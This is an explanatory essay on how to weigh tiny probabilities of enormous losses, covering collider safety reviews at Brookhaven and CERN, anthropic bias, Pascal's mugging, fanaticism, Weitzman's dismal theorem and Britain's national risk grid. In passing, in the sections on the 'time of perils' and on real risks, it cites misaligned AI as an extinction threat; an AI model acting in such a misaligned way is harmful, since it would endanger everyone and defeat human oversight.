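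The comparison is loose because some retractions are for misconduct, a retracted paper can still have a true conclusion, and physics may have a different error rate from medicine. More people also check a safety report on a machine that might destroy the Earth than check an ordinary paper. Even so, a failure rate anywhere near 1 in a billion would be hard to defend.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, knew the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese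 fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

If an argument's theory, model and calculation each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of failing. Someone else can find a mistake in the units by repeating the calculation, but Kelvin could not have discovered radioactivity by rechecking his estimate of the Earth's age.

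### The dispute over the Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. In *Scientific American*, the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed a reader's worry about black holes but mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract and absorb a nucleus, then keep growing until it had consumed the planet. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but according to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), questions about the collider's safety then spread through the media.

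The laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) found strong theoretical reasons to think that no dangerous strangelet could form. They also looked for evidence from similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei, have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years. The committee estimated that roughly 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei had occurred there, compared with the 200 billion gold collisions planned at RHIC over ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

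The match isn't exact, because gold is not iron and any strangelets would move at different speeds. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so a strangelet would fly onwards and might break up before it stopped. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to avoid the speed problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of these collisions would make slow strangelets, which would drift into newly forming stars and eventually blow them up. From the observed number of exploding stars, they calculated that the risk from RHIC was below 2 in a billion a year, and concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

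Adrian Kent pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the conclusion does not follow. A risk of 2 in a billion per year gives about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over 500 million years. Over RHIC's planned ten years, the risk is 1 in 50 million, or 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Kent doubted that any government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. The Brookhaven committee had described a limit equivalent to about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

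These figures are upper limits, and Kent stresses that the true risk may be zero. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply such a limit by the world's population. Anyone reassured only by a limit, however, has to be willing to go ahead even if the risk is that high, so the multiplication is reasonable as long as the resulting 120 deaths are not treated as a prediction. Kent compared the limit with British rules on radioactive waste, which accept at most a 1 in a million yearly chance of an accident that would typically kill about five people. Scaled by the number of deaths, the equivalent maximum chance of killing everyone is about 1 in a million billion a year.

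After Kent's criticism, the committee removed its reassuring descriptions and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Its recalculated limits were ten times lower, but it accepted that they could all fail if strangelets had certain unfortunate properties. Kent (2000) gives examples in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. A strangelet that lasted for more than a millionth of a second but less than a million years might destroy the Earth, yet decay in space before it reached a star. If only collisions between very heavy nuclei such as gold were dangerous, the Moon's survival would give no limit. The committee therefore based its case in the revised report on the theoretical arguments.

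As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new approval based on the revised case, and in April 2003 its website still offered the original report. Kent also made a mistake, overstating one of the committee's limits by a factor of two. The error did not affect his conclusion, but it was in print for more than ten years before he corrected it in 2015.

The committee's worst mistake was in interpreting the resulting number, so it doesn't fit neatly under theory, model or calculation. Ord and colleagues were more worried about hidden errors. They counted about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the yearly risk it was supposed to rule out.

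### Several safety arguments at once

When CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), most of the worry was about microscopic black holes. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory had undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that accelerators of the time could not make them. CERN's 2003 safety report then relied on the theory that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. Some physicists questioned whether this was certain, and by 2008 CERN had a much more complex case, as *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts. Replacing a failed argument is reasonable, but the earlier arguments had also sounded conclusive.

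Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun. The objection, as at Brookhaven, is that a black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, while a slower one made in the LHC might stay. The comparison also has to be repeated for each more powerful machine, as Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did for a proposed successor in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*.

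Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, deal with the objection in three stages:

- Basic quantum principles, and not just Hawking's original derivation, imply that tiny black holes decay almost immediately.
- If they did not decay, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, and both have survived.
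- If they were stable and also lost their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies, or grow fast enough to have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Astronomers can see that such stars last for billions of years.

The last stage depends on the distance at which hidden extra dimensions would begin to change gravity. If it is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly inside the Earth to matter. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes should already have destroyed dense stars that we still observe. The two ranges overlap, so a modest error in either limit would not leave a gap between them.

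As with the factory's three safety valves, multiplying the arguments' chances of failure is right only if they fail independently. Suppose each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of one mistake that ruins all three. The chance that all three fail is then about 1 in 10,000, so the second and third arguments have reduced the chance of failure only tenfold.

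One link between the black hole arguments strengthens the case for safety. A dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating, and physicists expect both processes to follow from much the same quantum principles. If those principles are wrong, the black hole would probably keep its charge, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun would again be evidence of safety.

The people who made the safety arguments were less independent than the arguments themselves. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's review worked in CERN's own theory division, and one of the five, Mangano, also co-wrote the black hole study. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part. He also recommends giving a second team the job of finding flaws, as do Ord and colleagues.

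Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster would then have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument in the safety report had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume the chance was that low without further argument, and concluded that the report should not be the final word. The LHC has since run for years without a disaster, but this would almost certainly have happened even if the risk were 1 in 10 million.

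### Disasters that leave no one to record them

Some of the cosmic-ray evidence has the same weakness as the record of failed doomsday forecasts, because only survivors can check it. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom warn that the planet's long survival therefore gives a false sense of security.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrate the bias with an enormous volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving. Across 200 such planets, we would expect eruptions on 100, with people surviving on ten of those. People would also still be living on the 100 planets without an eruption. Only ten of these 110 inhabited planets, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past, so the record would understate the true chance by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive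 an eruption, no inhabited planet would have one in its past.

One way to correct for this is to use evidence that would exist even if the disaster were common. Astronomers can count asteroids near the Earth instead of craters on it. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or strange matter, and that very old stars are plentiful.

This does not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and so arrive without warning. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the Earth's age. If such events often wiped out whole regions of space, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that such natural disasters happen at most about once in a billion years. Assuming that nature triggers them at least 1,000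 times as often as accelerators do, they put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion a year.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent argues that the correction itself contains a fundamental error. A strangelet or an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet, so a planet that formed late has not had to survive more of these disasters than one that formed early, and its formation date is no evidence of how common they are. Kent adds that, on the Brookhaven committee's most cautious assumptions, nature might trigger disasters only ten times as often as accelerators. His main objection seems right for strangelets and asteroids but weaker for vacuum decay, which could destroy a region before its planets formed. The 1 in a trillion figure is therefore much less secure than it looked.

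Other philosophers doubt that the bias matters. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, calls it "essentially irrelevant to estimating risks", because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on what they could have seen instead. If the record is long enough, he argues, the observed frequency of eruptions is still a good guide to the risk.

Survival might count as evidence that a planet is safe. Suppose half of all planets are safe, while the other half have a 50% chance of a fatal disaster in each of ten ages. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the dangerous planets would survive all ten, so people on a planet that has survived that long are very probably on a safe one. This reasoning is harder to apply to a danger built into the laws of nature, because the danger would be the same on every planet. In a large enough universe, some people would survive even if the laws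 were deadly, and it is disputed whether they could treat their own existence as a sign that the laws are safe.

Even a perfectly unbiased record would cover only old dangers. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* draws on many thousands of years of human survival but has to leave out nuclear weapons and man-made climate change.

### The guess inside the formula

Ord and colleagues' argument is weakest where it relies on the chance of disaster if the safety case fails. They admit that people have very little idea what that chance is. The table shows how much it matters when a report has calculated a risk of 1 in a billion.

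| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total if disaster would then be 1 in 1,000 | Total if it would be 1 in a million | Total if it would be 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 900 million | 1 in a billion |

A flaw in a safety report doesn't create a danger. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, space would need extra dimensions of a suitable size, and black holes would have to be stable and lose their charge. There would also have to be some reason why the dense stars have survived. Most mistakes in the report would leave these conditions as unlikely as before, so the 0.15% that Ord and colleagues considered bold may be too high. They could fairly reply that someone should make this argument explicitly, because the safety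 report didn't.

The correction doesn't raise every small probability. Suppose a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and there is a 1% chance that the draw is faulty. If the fault is no more likely to favour this ticket than any other, the ticket's chance of winning is still 1 in 100 million.

Another worry is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. (Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss dictates a decision, is a related problem.) Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. For colliders, people have described a mechanism, so the risks need not cancel. But Kent allows that physics research may have a small chance of leading to a discovery that saves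 many lives. When the risk of catastrophe is already tiny, the chance of such a discovery could be larger.

Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take the report's 1 in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the corrected figure of 1 in a million is right still brings the overall risk to about 1 in 10 million. This is a good reply to general doubts about the method, but it assumes that the guess behind the 1 in a million figure is right.

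### What a model can settle

If a calculated risk is low enough, any estimate of its true size depends mostly on a guess about what happens if the calculation is wrong. This weakens the contrast between calculated risks and guesses that people usually draw when they demand a model before they will prioritise a risk. An official who ranks a risk at 1 in a billion has made such a guess without noticing, much like one who leaves an unmodelled disaster out of the ranking.

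A good model can still lower the estimate of a risk a great deal. Suppose its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and a failure would return readers to their earlier estimate. Someone who had put the danger at 1 in a million could then accept a figure close to 1 in a billion, while someone who had put it at 1% could go no lower than about 1 in 100,000. The same calculation might therefore settle the matter for a far-fetched danger but not for a plausible one.

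A safety argument can also be convincing without giving a probability. In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski and colleagues gave strong physical reasons why it would not, without estimating the odds. The writer Pearl Buck later reported that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, had been willing to accept a chance of up to three in a million, and that the calculated risk had been slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation that would support such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told him through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Requiring a number would have meant accepting Compton's figure and rejecting Konopinski's argument, so it would be better to require an argument that outsiders can check.

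## Whether tiny chances of enormous losses should dominate

A ranking by expected loss can put a disaster first even when everyone agrees it is extremely unlikely, if the harm is large enough. On Bostrom's figure of 10 million billion future people, lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million saves 100 million expected lives, a hundred times as many as a vaccine certain to save a million people. Someone can therefore move a danger up the ranking by describing a bigger disaster, without finding better evidence.

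### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows where this can lead. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for the wallet of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of heaven was worth betting on. The mugger promises to come back the next day with more money. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times what the wallet contains. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver a fortune than a small sum.

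The mugger then says that he has magic powers and can grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his promise (a quadrillion is a million billion). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal can therefore expect to gain 100 happy days by giving up one, so he hands over his wallet. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's original version, in which the mugger instead threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. A victim who followed maximin would also give in, because maximin ignores how unlikely the threat is.

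Pascal might have done better to keep using his earlier argument, that the mugger gains nothing by promising more if every tenfold increase in the promise makes it at least ten times less believable. But maximising expected value does not require anyone's beliefs to work like this, and it is hard to say why a magician should be ten times less likely to grant 10,000 days than 1,000. Pascal could also reply, as Ord and colleagues did about the dropped pencil, that some equally unlikely being might reward him for refusing. However, the two chances would have to be almost exactly equal, because even a tiny difference becomes huge when multiplied by quadrillions of days.

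### Fanaticism and the alternatives

Philosophers call the view behind Pascal's choice fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the claim that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure good. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) extends the idea to losses, so that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse. A fanatical government would accept the certainty of an epidemic to make a large enough catastrophe very slightly less likely.

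Most people find it absurd that tiny chances of enormous losses should dominate decisions, but that conclusion is surprisingly hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by a thousandth. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

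Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every trade reckless, which means nearly the same as fanatical. Someone who refuses a trade is timid, because they give up an enormous gain to avoid a minute extra risk. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which makes it hard to rank anything.

One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Suppose a ministry scores a disaster that kills *d* billion people as *d* ÷ (*d* + 1), so that no score can reach 1. A single death scores about 1 in a billion. If a threat has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of coming true, its expected score is less than a ten-millionth of the score for one death, whatever the mugger threatens to do, and the ministry can ignore him.

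The limit causes trouble in real catastrophes, however. The first billion deaths score 0.5, but if seven billion people have already died, another billion add only 1/72, a thirty-sixth as much. Saving a billion people would therefore matter far less if many others were already dead. Wilkinson also argues that the right choice today could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, so a government might have to consult Egyptologists about a bet unrelated to Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas add that a limit leads to extreme caution even when the odds are ordinary. Suppose ten billion happy years were already close to the limit. Someone tossing a coin for them would refuse to swap the prize for 10⁸⁰ years if losing then meant one extra second of misery.

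Another way to be timid is to ignore any probability below a threshold, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. Whether a danger counts then depends on how people describe it. With a threshold of 1 in a million, an annual ranking would omit a disaster that has a 1 in 10 million chance of happening each year. A ranking for the century would include it, because its chance over that period is about 1 in 100,000. An analyst could also exclude a danger by dividing it into separate versions until each fell below the threshold.

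Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version of the rule, which orders outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. This solves the problem of divided dangers. But creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold would still be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

Wilkinson argues that some such oddity is unavoidable. Suppose no prize, however large, could make a 1 in a million chance of winning it better than saving 1,000 people for certain. Some prize might still make the chance better than saving one person. But if both that prize and the number of people saved for certain are then multiplied by 1,000, the ranking reverses, although only the scale has changed. If no prize would make the chance better than saving even one person, then somewhere between 1 in a million and certainty, an imperceptible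 drop in probability must outweigh any increase in the prize.

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people may ignore small probabilities because they live only once. Maximising expected value works well for someone who can repeat a gamble many times, but nobody lives long enough to do that with Pascal's gamble. Wilkinson replies that moral choices are different, because many people make them and their results average out across the world. This reply is reasonable for a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a village, but much weaker for a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance, which would need about 10 quadrillion independent attempts before a success became likely. It is weaker still for extinction, which can happen only once.

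Accepting fanaticism also has strange results. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on without end. Each prize adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite, and the gamble is worth more than any prize it could pay. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on very weak assumptions, reckless people must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. A ministry that applied the same reasoning to losses would have to give a prophecy of eternal torment priority over nuclear war unless it was certain the prophecy was false.

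None of these theories is satisfactory. Bernoulli's threshold is the least suitable for ranking catastrophes, since an official can change the result by changing the period or the categories. An upper limit gives sensible answers about muggers but doubtful ones about the worst disasters. Unlimited expected loss fails mainly when the probability is extremely small and unsupported by evidence.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

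When economists tried to work out how much to spend on climate change, they found a sum that grows without limit, like the one in the St Petersburg gamble. This can arise for any danger where the chance of a loss falls too slowly as the size of the loss increases. In this invented example, the chance of losing more than $1 billion is 1 in 10 each year, and the chance falls tenfold each time that threshold rises tenfold.

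| Size of loss | Chance in a given year | Amount added to the average | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1–10 billion | 9 in 100 | $230 million | $230 million |
| $10–100 billion | 9 in 1,000 | $230 million | $460 million |
| $100 billion–1 trillion | 9 in 10,000 | $230 million | $690 million |
| $1–10 trillion | 9 in 100,000 | $230 million | $920 million |

The losses grow as fast as their chances shrink, so every row adds the same amount and the average keeps rising as larger losses are included. An analyst who stops at $10 trillion gets an average twice as large as one who stops at $100 billion. If each tenfold larger loss were five times rarer, every row would add twice as much as the one before. If it were a hundred times rarer, every row would add a tenth as much as the one before, and the larger losses would hardly matter.

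Financial losses have a limit, because people cannot lose more than everything they have. But economists usually assume that a dollar matters more to people the less they have. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) assumes in its calculations that halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit.

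Weitzman's "dismal theorem" states that, if the tail is fat enough, there is no finite limit to what people should give up today to have a little more in the future. He argues that such tails are almost unavoidable when people learn about a danger from limited data. On a bell curve, a result ten standard deviations above the average has a chance of less than 1 in 10²³. But suppose there is a 1% chance that the true spread is five times as large. With that larger spread, the same result is only two standard deviations above the average, so its overall chance rises to about 1 in 4,400. Allowing for any spread, however large, gives the overall distribution a fat tail. More data reduces the problem but never removes it, because extreme events are the ones missing from the data.

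Weitzman started from 22 studies of how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and added a rough allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils. He estimated a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance above 20°C, and called these figures "unbelievably crude".

To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumed that consumption could not fall below a certain minimum, which he derived from the value people might put on the survival of civilisation. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%, and an extra dollar in the worst case counts a hundred times as much as it does with the 1% minimum. Nobody knows which value is better, so the recommended climate policy can depend on a number that is close to a guess. Weitzman concluded that analysts who leave out the tail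 should have to explain why it doesn't matter. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind this argument than to its technical form.

### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

The climate economist William Nordhaus objected to Weitzman's assumption that near-zero consumption is infinitely bad. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. On this assumption, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. Few people would accept this conclusion, which is another example of fanaticism. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, notes that the assumption could also justify giving up close to 100% of GDP to reduce emissions.

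Pindyck shows that limiting how valuable an extra dollar can become makes the answer finite even with a fat tail. A thin tail can then justify more spending than a fat one. For example, if every loss of more than half of consumption counts the same, a 5% chance of losing slightly more than half is worse than a 3% chance of losing nearly everything. Weitzman had already accepted that a limit would remove the infinity, but he objected that the result would then depend on the limit. Pindyck does not say in his reply where the limit should be. Cai reports that one well-known climate model restricts its economic shocks to a finite range so that its averages stay finite.

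Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history, using the output of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and a separate study of 24 countries over about a century. The curves he fitted imply that a collapse to a quarter of former output is between about 5 and 23 times rarer than a collapse to half. By Weitzman's own figure, an extra dollar is only four times as valuable after the deeper collapse as after the shallower one, so the average value of an extra dollar stays finite. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a real case where the dismal theorem applied.

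The history is less reassuring than this suggests. Nordhaus's estimate for the worst collapses was so uncertain that the true figure could be about three instead of five, low enough for the theorem to apply. The countries that collapsed also had neighbours that could trade with them and send aid, which would not be true after a global catastrophe.

Nordhaus's best argument is that an infinite expected loss does not make any particular measure infinitely valuable. If no measure could stop the largest asteroids, they should have no effect on the asteroid budget, however much they add to the expected loss. He also suggests a useful test for whether the tail matters. Suppose planning for a once-in-a-century earthquake means building at least 100 metres from a fault. Engineers can then repeat the calculation for rarer earthquakes. If the distance stays close to 100 metres, they can leave out the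 tail. If it keeps rising to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the calculation has no best answer, and somebody has to decide openly where to stop.

### Several catastrophes at once

Even when the calculation for each risk gives a clear answer, those answers may not hold when the risks are considered together. Martin and Pindyck (2015) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would be worth its cost. This is easiest to see when the costs are large. In Jones's main case, the best amount to spend on AI risk was 15.8% of GDP a year. Spending that much on each of seven dangers would take more than all of GDP. Long before that point, each further sacrifice would hurt more than the last because people would be much poorer.

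Martin and Pindyck warn that judging catastrophes one at a time can lead to policies that are far from the best. They worked out which of seven to avert: a virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* explains that the choice depends in a complicated way on how much people dislike risk and how patient they are. Judging programmes one at a time is less of a problem when they are small, because a government can fund both a wastewater monitoring scheme and a telescope without making its citizens noticeably poorer.

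### Shrinking rough estimates

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks the trouble begins earlier, when people take a rough estimate at face value. In GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, he argues that they should combine it with a prior, meaning what they would have expected before seeing the estimate. If both follow bell curves and the prior has a mean of 0, the formula is:

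adjusted estimate = estimate × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

Variance measures how widely values spread around their average. In the table, the prior variance is 1, so most projects do about as much good as the average one, which scores 0.

| Estimated value of a project | Error variance | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | about 1 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | about 0.1 |

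The project with the lowest estimate ranks highest because its estimate is the most reliable. If a mugger makes his claim ten times larger and its error also grows tenfold, his offer becomes less attractive. Karnofsky's method also explains why an official might reasonably prefer a well-tested flood barrier to a speculative project with a much higher calculated value.

It fails when the errors don't grow with the size of the claim. If the error variance stays at 100, an estimate of 10,000 shrinks only to 99, so the largest claim dominates again.

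How far an estimate should shrink also depends on the shape of the prior. Under a normal prior with a variance of 1, a true value of 100 is a hundred standard deviations from the average, so the prior makes it practically impossible before anyone looks at the evidence. But some projects are hundreds of times better than others. If a typical project has a value of 1, and both the prior and the errors have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, an estimate of 100 shrinks only to 10, and one of a million to 1,000.

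GiveWell could base a prior on the many charities it had studied. There is no comparable record of attempts to prevent unmodelled disasters, so a prior for them may be as much of a guess as the estimate. The method is therefore more useful for choosing between two projects against the same danger than for deciding how much the danger matters.

### When other dangers remain

The case for giving enormous weight to tiny reductions in extinction risk usually depends on a long future. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that this future is worth much less if the risk of extinction is high. His paper *High risk, low reward*, which Riley Harris summarises, starts from a simple model in which every century is equally valuable and has the same risk of extinction.

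If the risk is 20% a century, people who survive this century can expect about five centuries in total, including this one. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by 10 percentage points, so the expected gain is 10% of five centuries, or half a century. If the risk is 2%, survivors can expect about 50 centuries, but halving this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by only 1 percentage point, so the expected gain is again half a century. Removing this century's risk would add one century in expectation in either case.

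The same reduction in risk is therefore worth less when the other risks are high. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth half a century when the total risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. Claiming that humanity faces many grave dangers thus weakens the argument that removing one of them would secure a vast future.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk fell to 0.1% per century after this one, people who survived this century could expect about 1,000 more, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would be worth ten centuries. Supporters of this "time of perils" hypothesis suggest that humanity will become wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, or that people will settle other planets. Thorstad finds these arguments unconvincing. Settling other planets, for instance, would give little protection against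 misaligned AI. Readers of Harris's summary complained that he had left out what they saw as the main reason to believe the hypothesis, which is that advanced AI, if it turns out well, might end the other dangers. The value of reducing AI risk would then depend heavily on a prediction about AI.

Thorstad's argument weakens only the part of the case that rests on future generations. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance that everyone dies this year by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, whatever happens in later centuries. The argument therefore does not affect Shulman and Thornley's calculation or Jones's main case.

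### Which real risks have tiny probabilities?

Most of the estimates in dispute are far higher than Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion, as Price pointed out for AI. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by AI before 2100 implies about 30 million expected deaths among eight billion people. Shulman and Thornley put the combined risk from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war at 17% or more over a century. These figures may be badly wrong, but someone who accepts them does not need fanaticism to justify spending to reduce the risks.

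Claiming that the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in a trillion would also require strong evidence. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that giving a probability below 1 in a million to a debatable claim that is hard to assess is generally a sign of extreme confidence. The philosophers' dispute does affect the answer for particle colliders, the clearest case of a tiny estimated probability. With Bostrom's figure of 10 million billion future people, even a 1 in a trillion chance of extinction amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, while a ministry that ignored chances below 1 in a million would count none.

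A risk can also be substantial even if one person has only a tiny chance of making a difference to it. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses this idea in a new version of the story, where a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to the minute chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's future. If every dollar of Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package contributed equally to its 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, a taxpayer's $2,000 would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 200 billion.

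The EA Forum compares such contributions to voting, where one ballot almost never decides the result. The comparison is fair as long as the contributions add up. If 200 million taxpayers each paid $2,000, the government could buy the whole package, so it makes sense to judge the package by its total effect. The mugger's case is different because he would be no more likely to have magic powers if 200 million people each gave him a wallet.

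## What official risk rankings leave out

Governments seldom let tiny chances of enormous losses dominate their plans. Many periodically list, score and compare the main dangers to their country in a national risk assessment, but these assessments rarely capture the largest possible losses. Assessors omit some, list others only in a mild form, and give others the same score as much smaller disasters.

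### How officials build the grid

Britain has one of the more comprehensive systems. Officials keep a classified assessment and publish a shorter version, most recently the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). They start with a list of hazards, 95 in the 2026 edition, and write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the hazard, excluding highly unlikely extremes.

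They then score how likely the scenario is over the next five years, or two years for deliberate attacks, because those threats change faster. They also score its impact on seven things, including human welfare, the economy and the environment. Outside experts review the scores, and each risk goes into one square of a five-by-five grid.

The likelihood bands below are from the 2026 guide. The impact bands are from *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, which Sam Hilton gave to a parliamentary committee in February 2021 while working with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

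| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 | up to £10 million |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | £10–100 million |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | £100 million–1 billion |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | £1–10 billion |
| 5 | above 25% | over 1,000 | over £10 billion |

### A top score with no upper limit

Each step up the scale multiplies the deaths by about five. Hilton calculates that if the scale continued past 5, Covid would score 7 or 8 and the 2008 financial crisis could score 7. On the same pattern, a disaster that killed everyone in Britain would score 11. On the real scale, all three score 5, the same as an accident that kills 1,001 people.

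In the 2026 grid, a pandemic that makes up to half the population ill is in the same square as a failure of the water supply. A nuclear miscalculation between countries other than Britain and its allies is in the same square as heatwaves and floods. One reason may be that officials, according to the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology*, focus on harm inside the country. But a large nuclear war abroad could ruin harvests in Britain if Sagan was right that it would darken and cool the planet.

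The likelihood scale has a similar problem at the bottom, where a 1 in 1,000 risk gets the same score as a 1 in 10,000 risk. In an example by Boyd and Wilson, two invented risks appear close together in the most serious corner of a grid, although one has 20 times as many expected deaths as the other.

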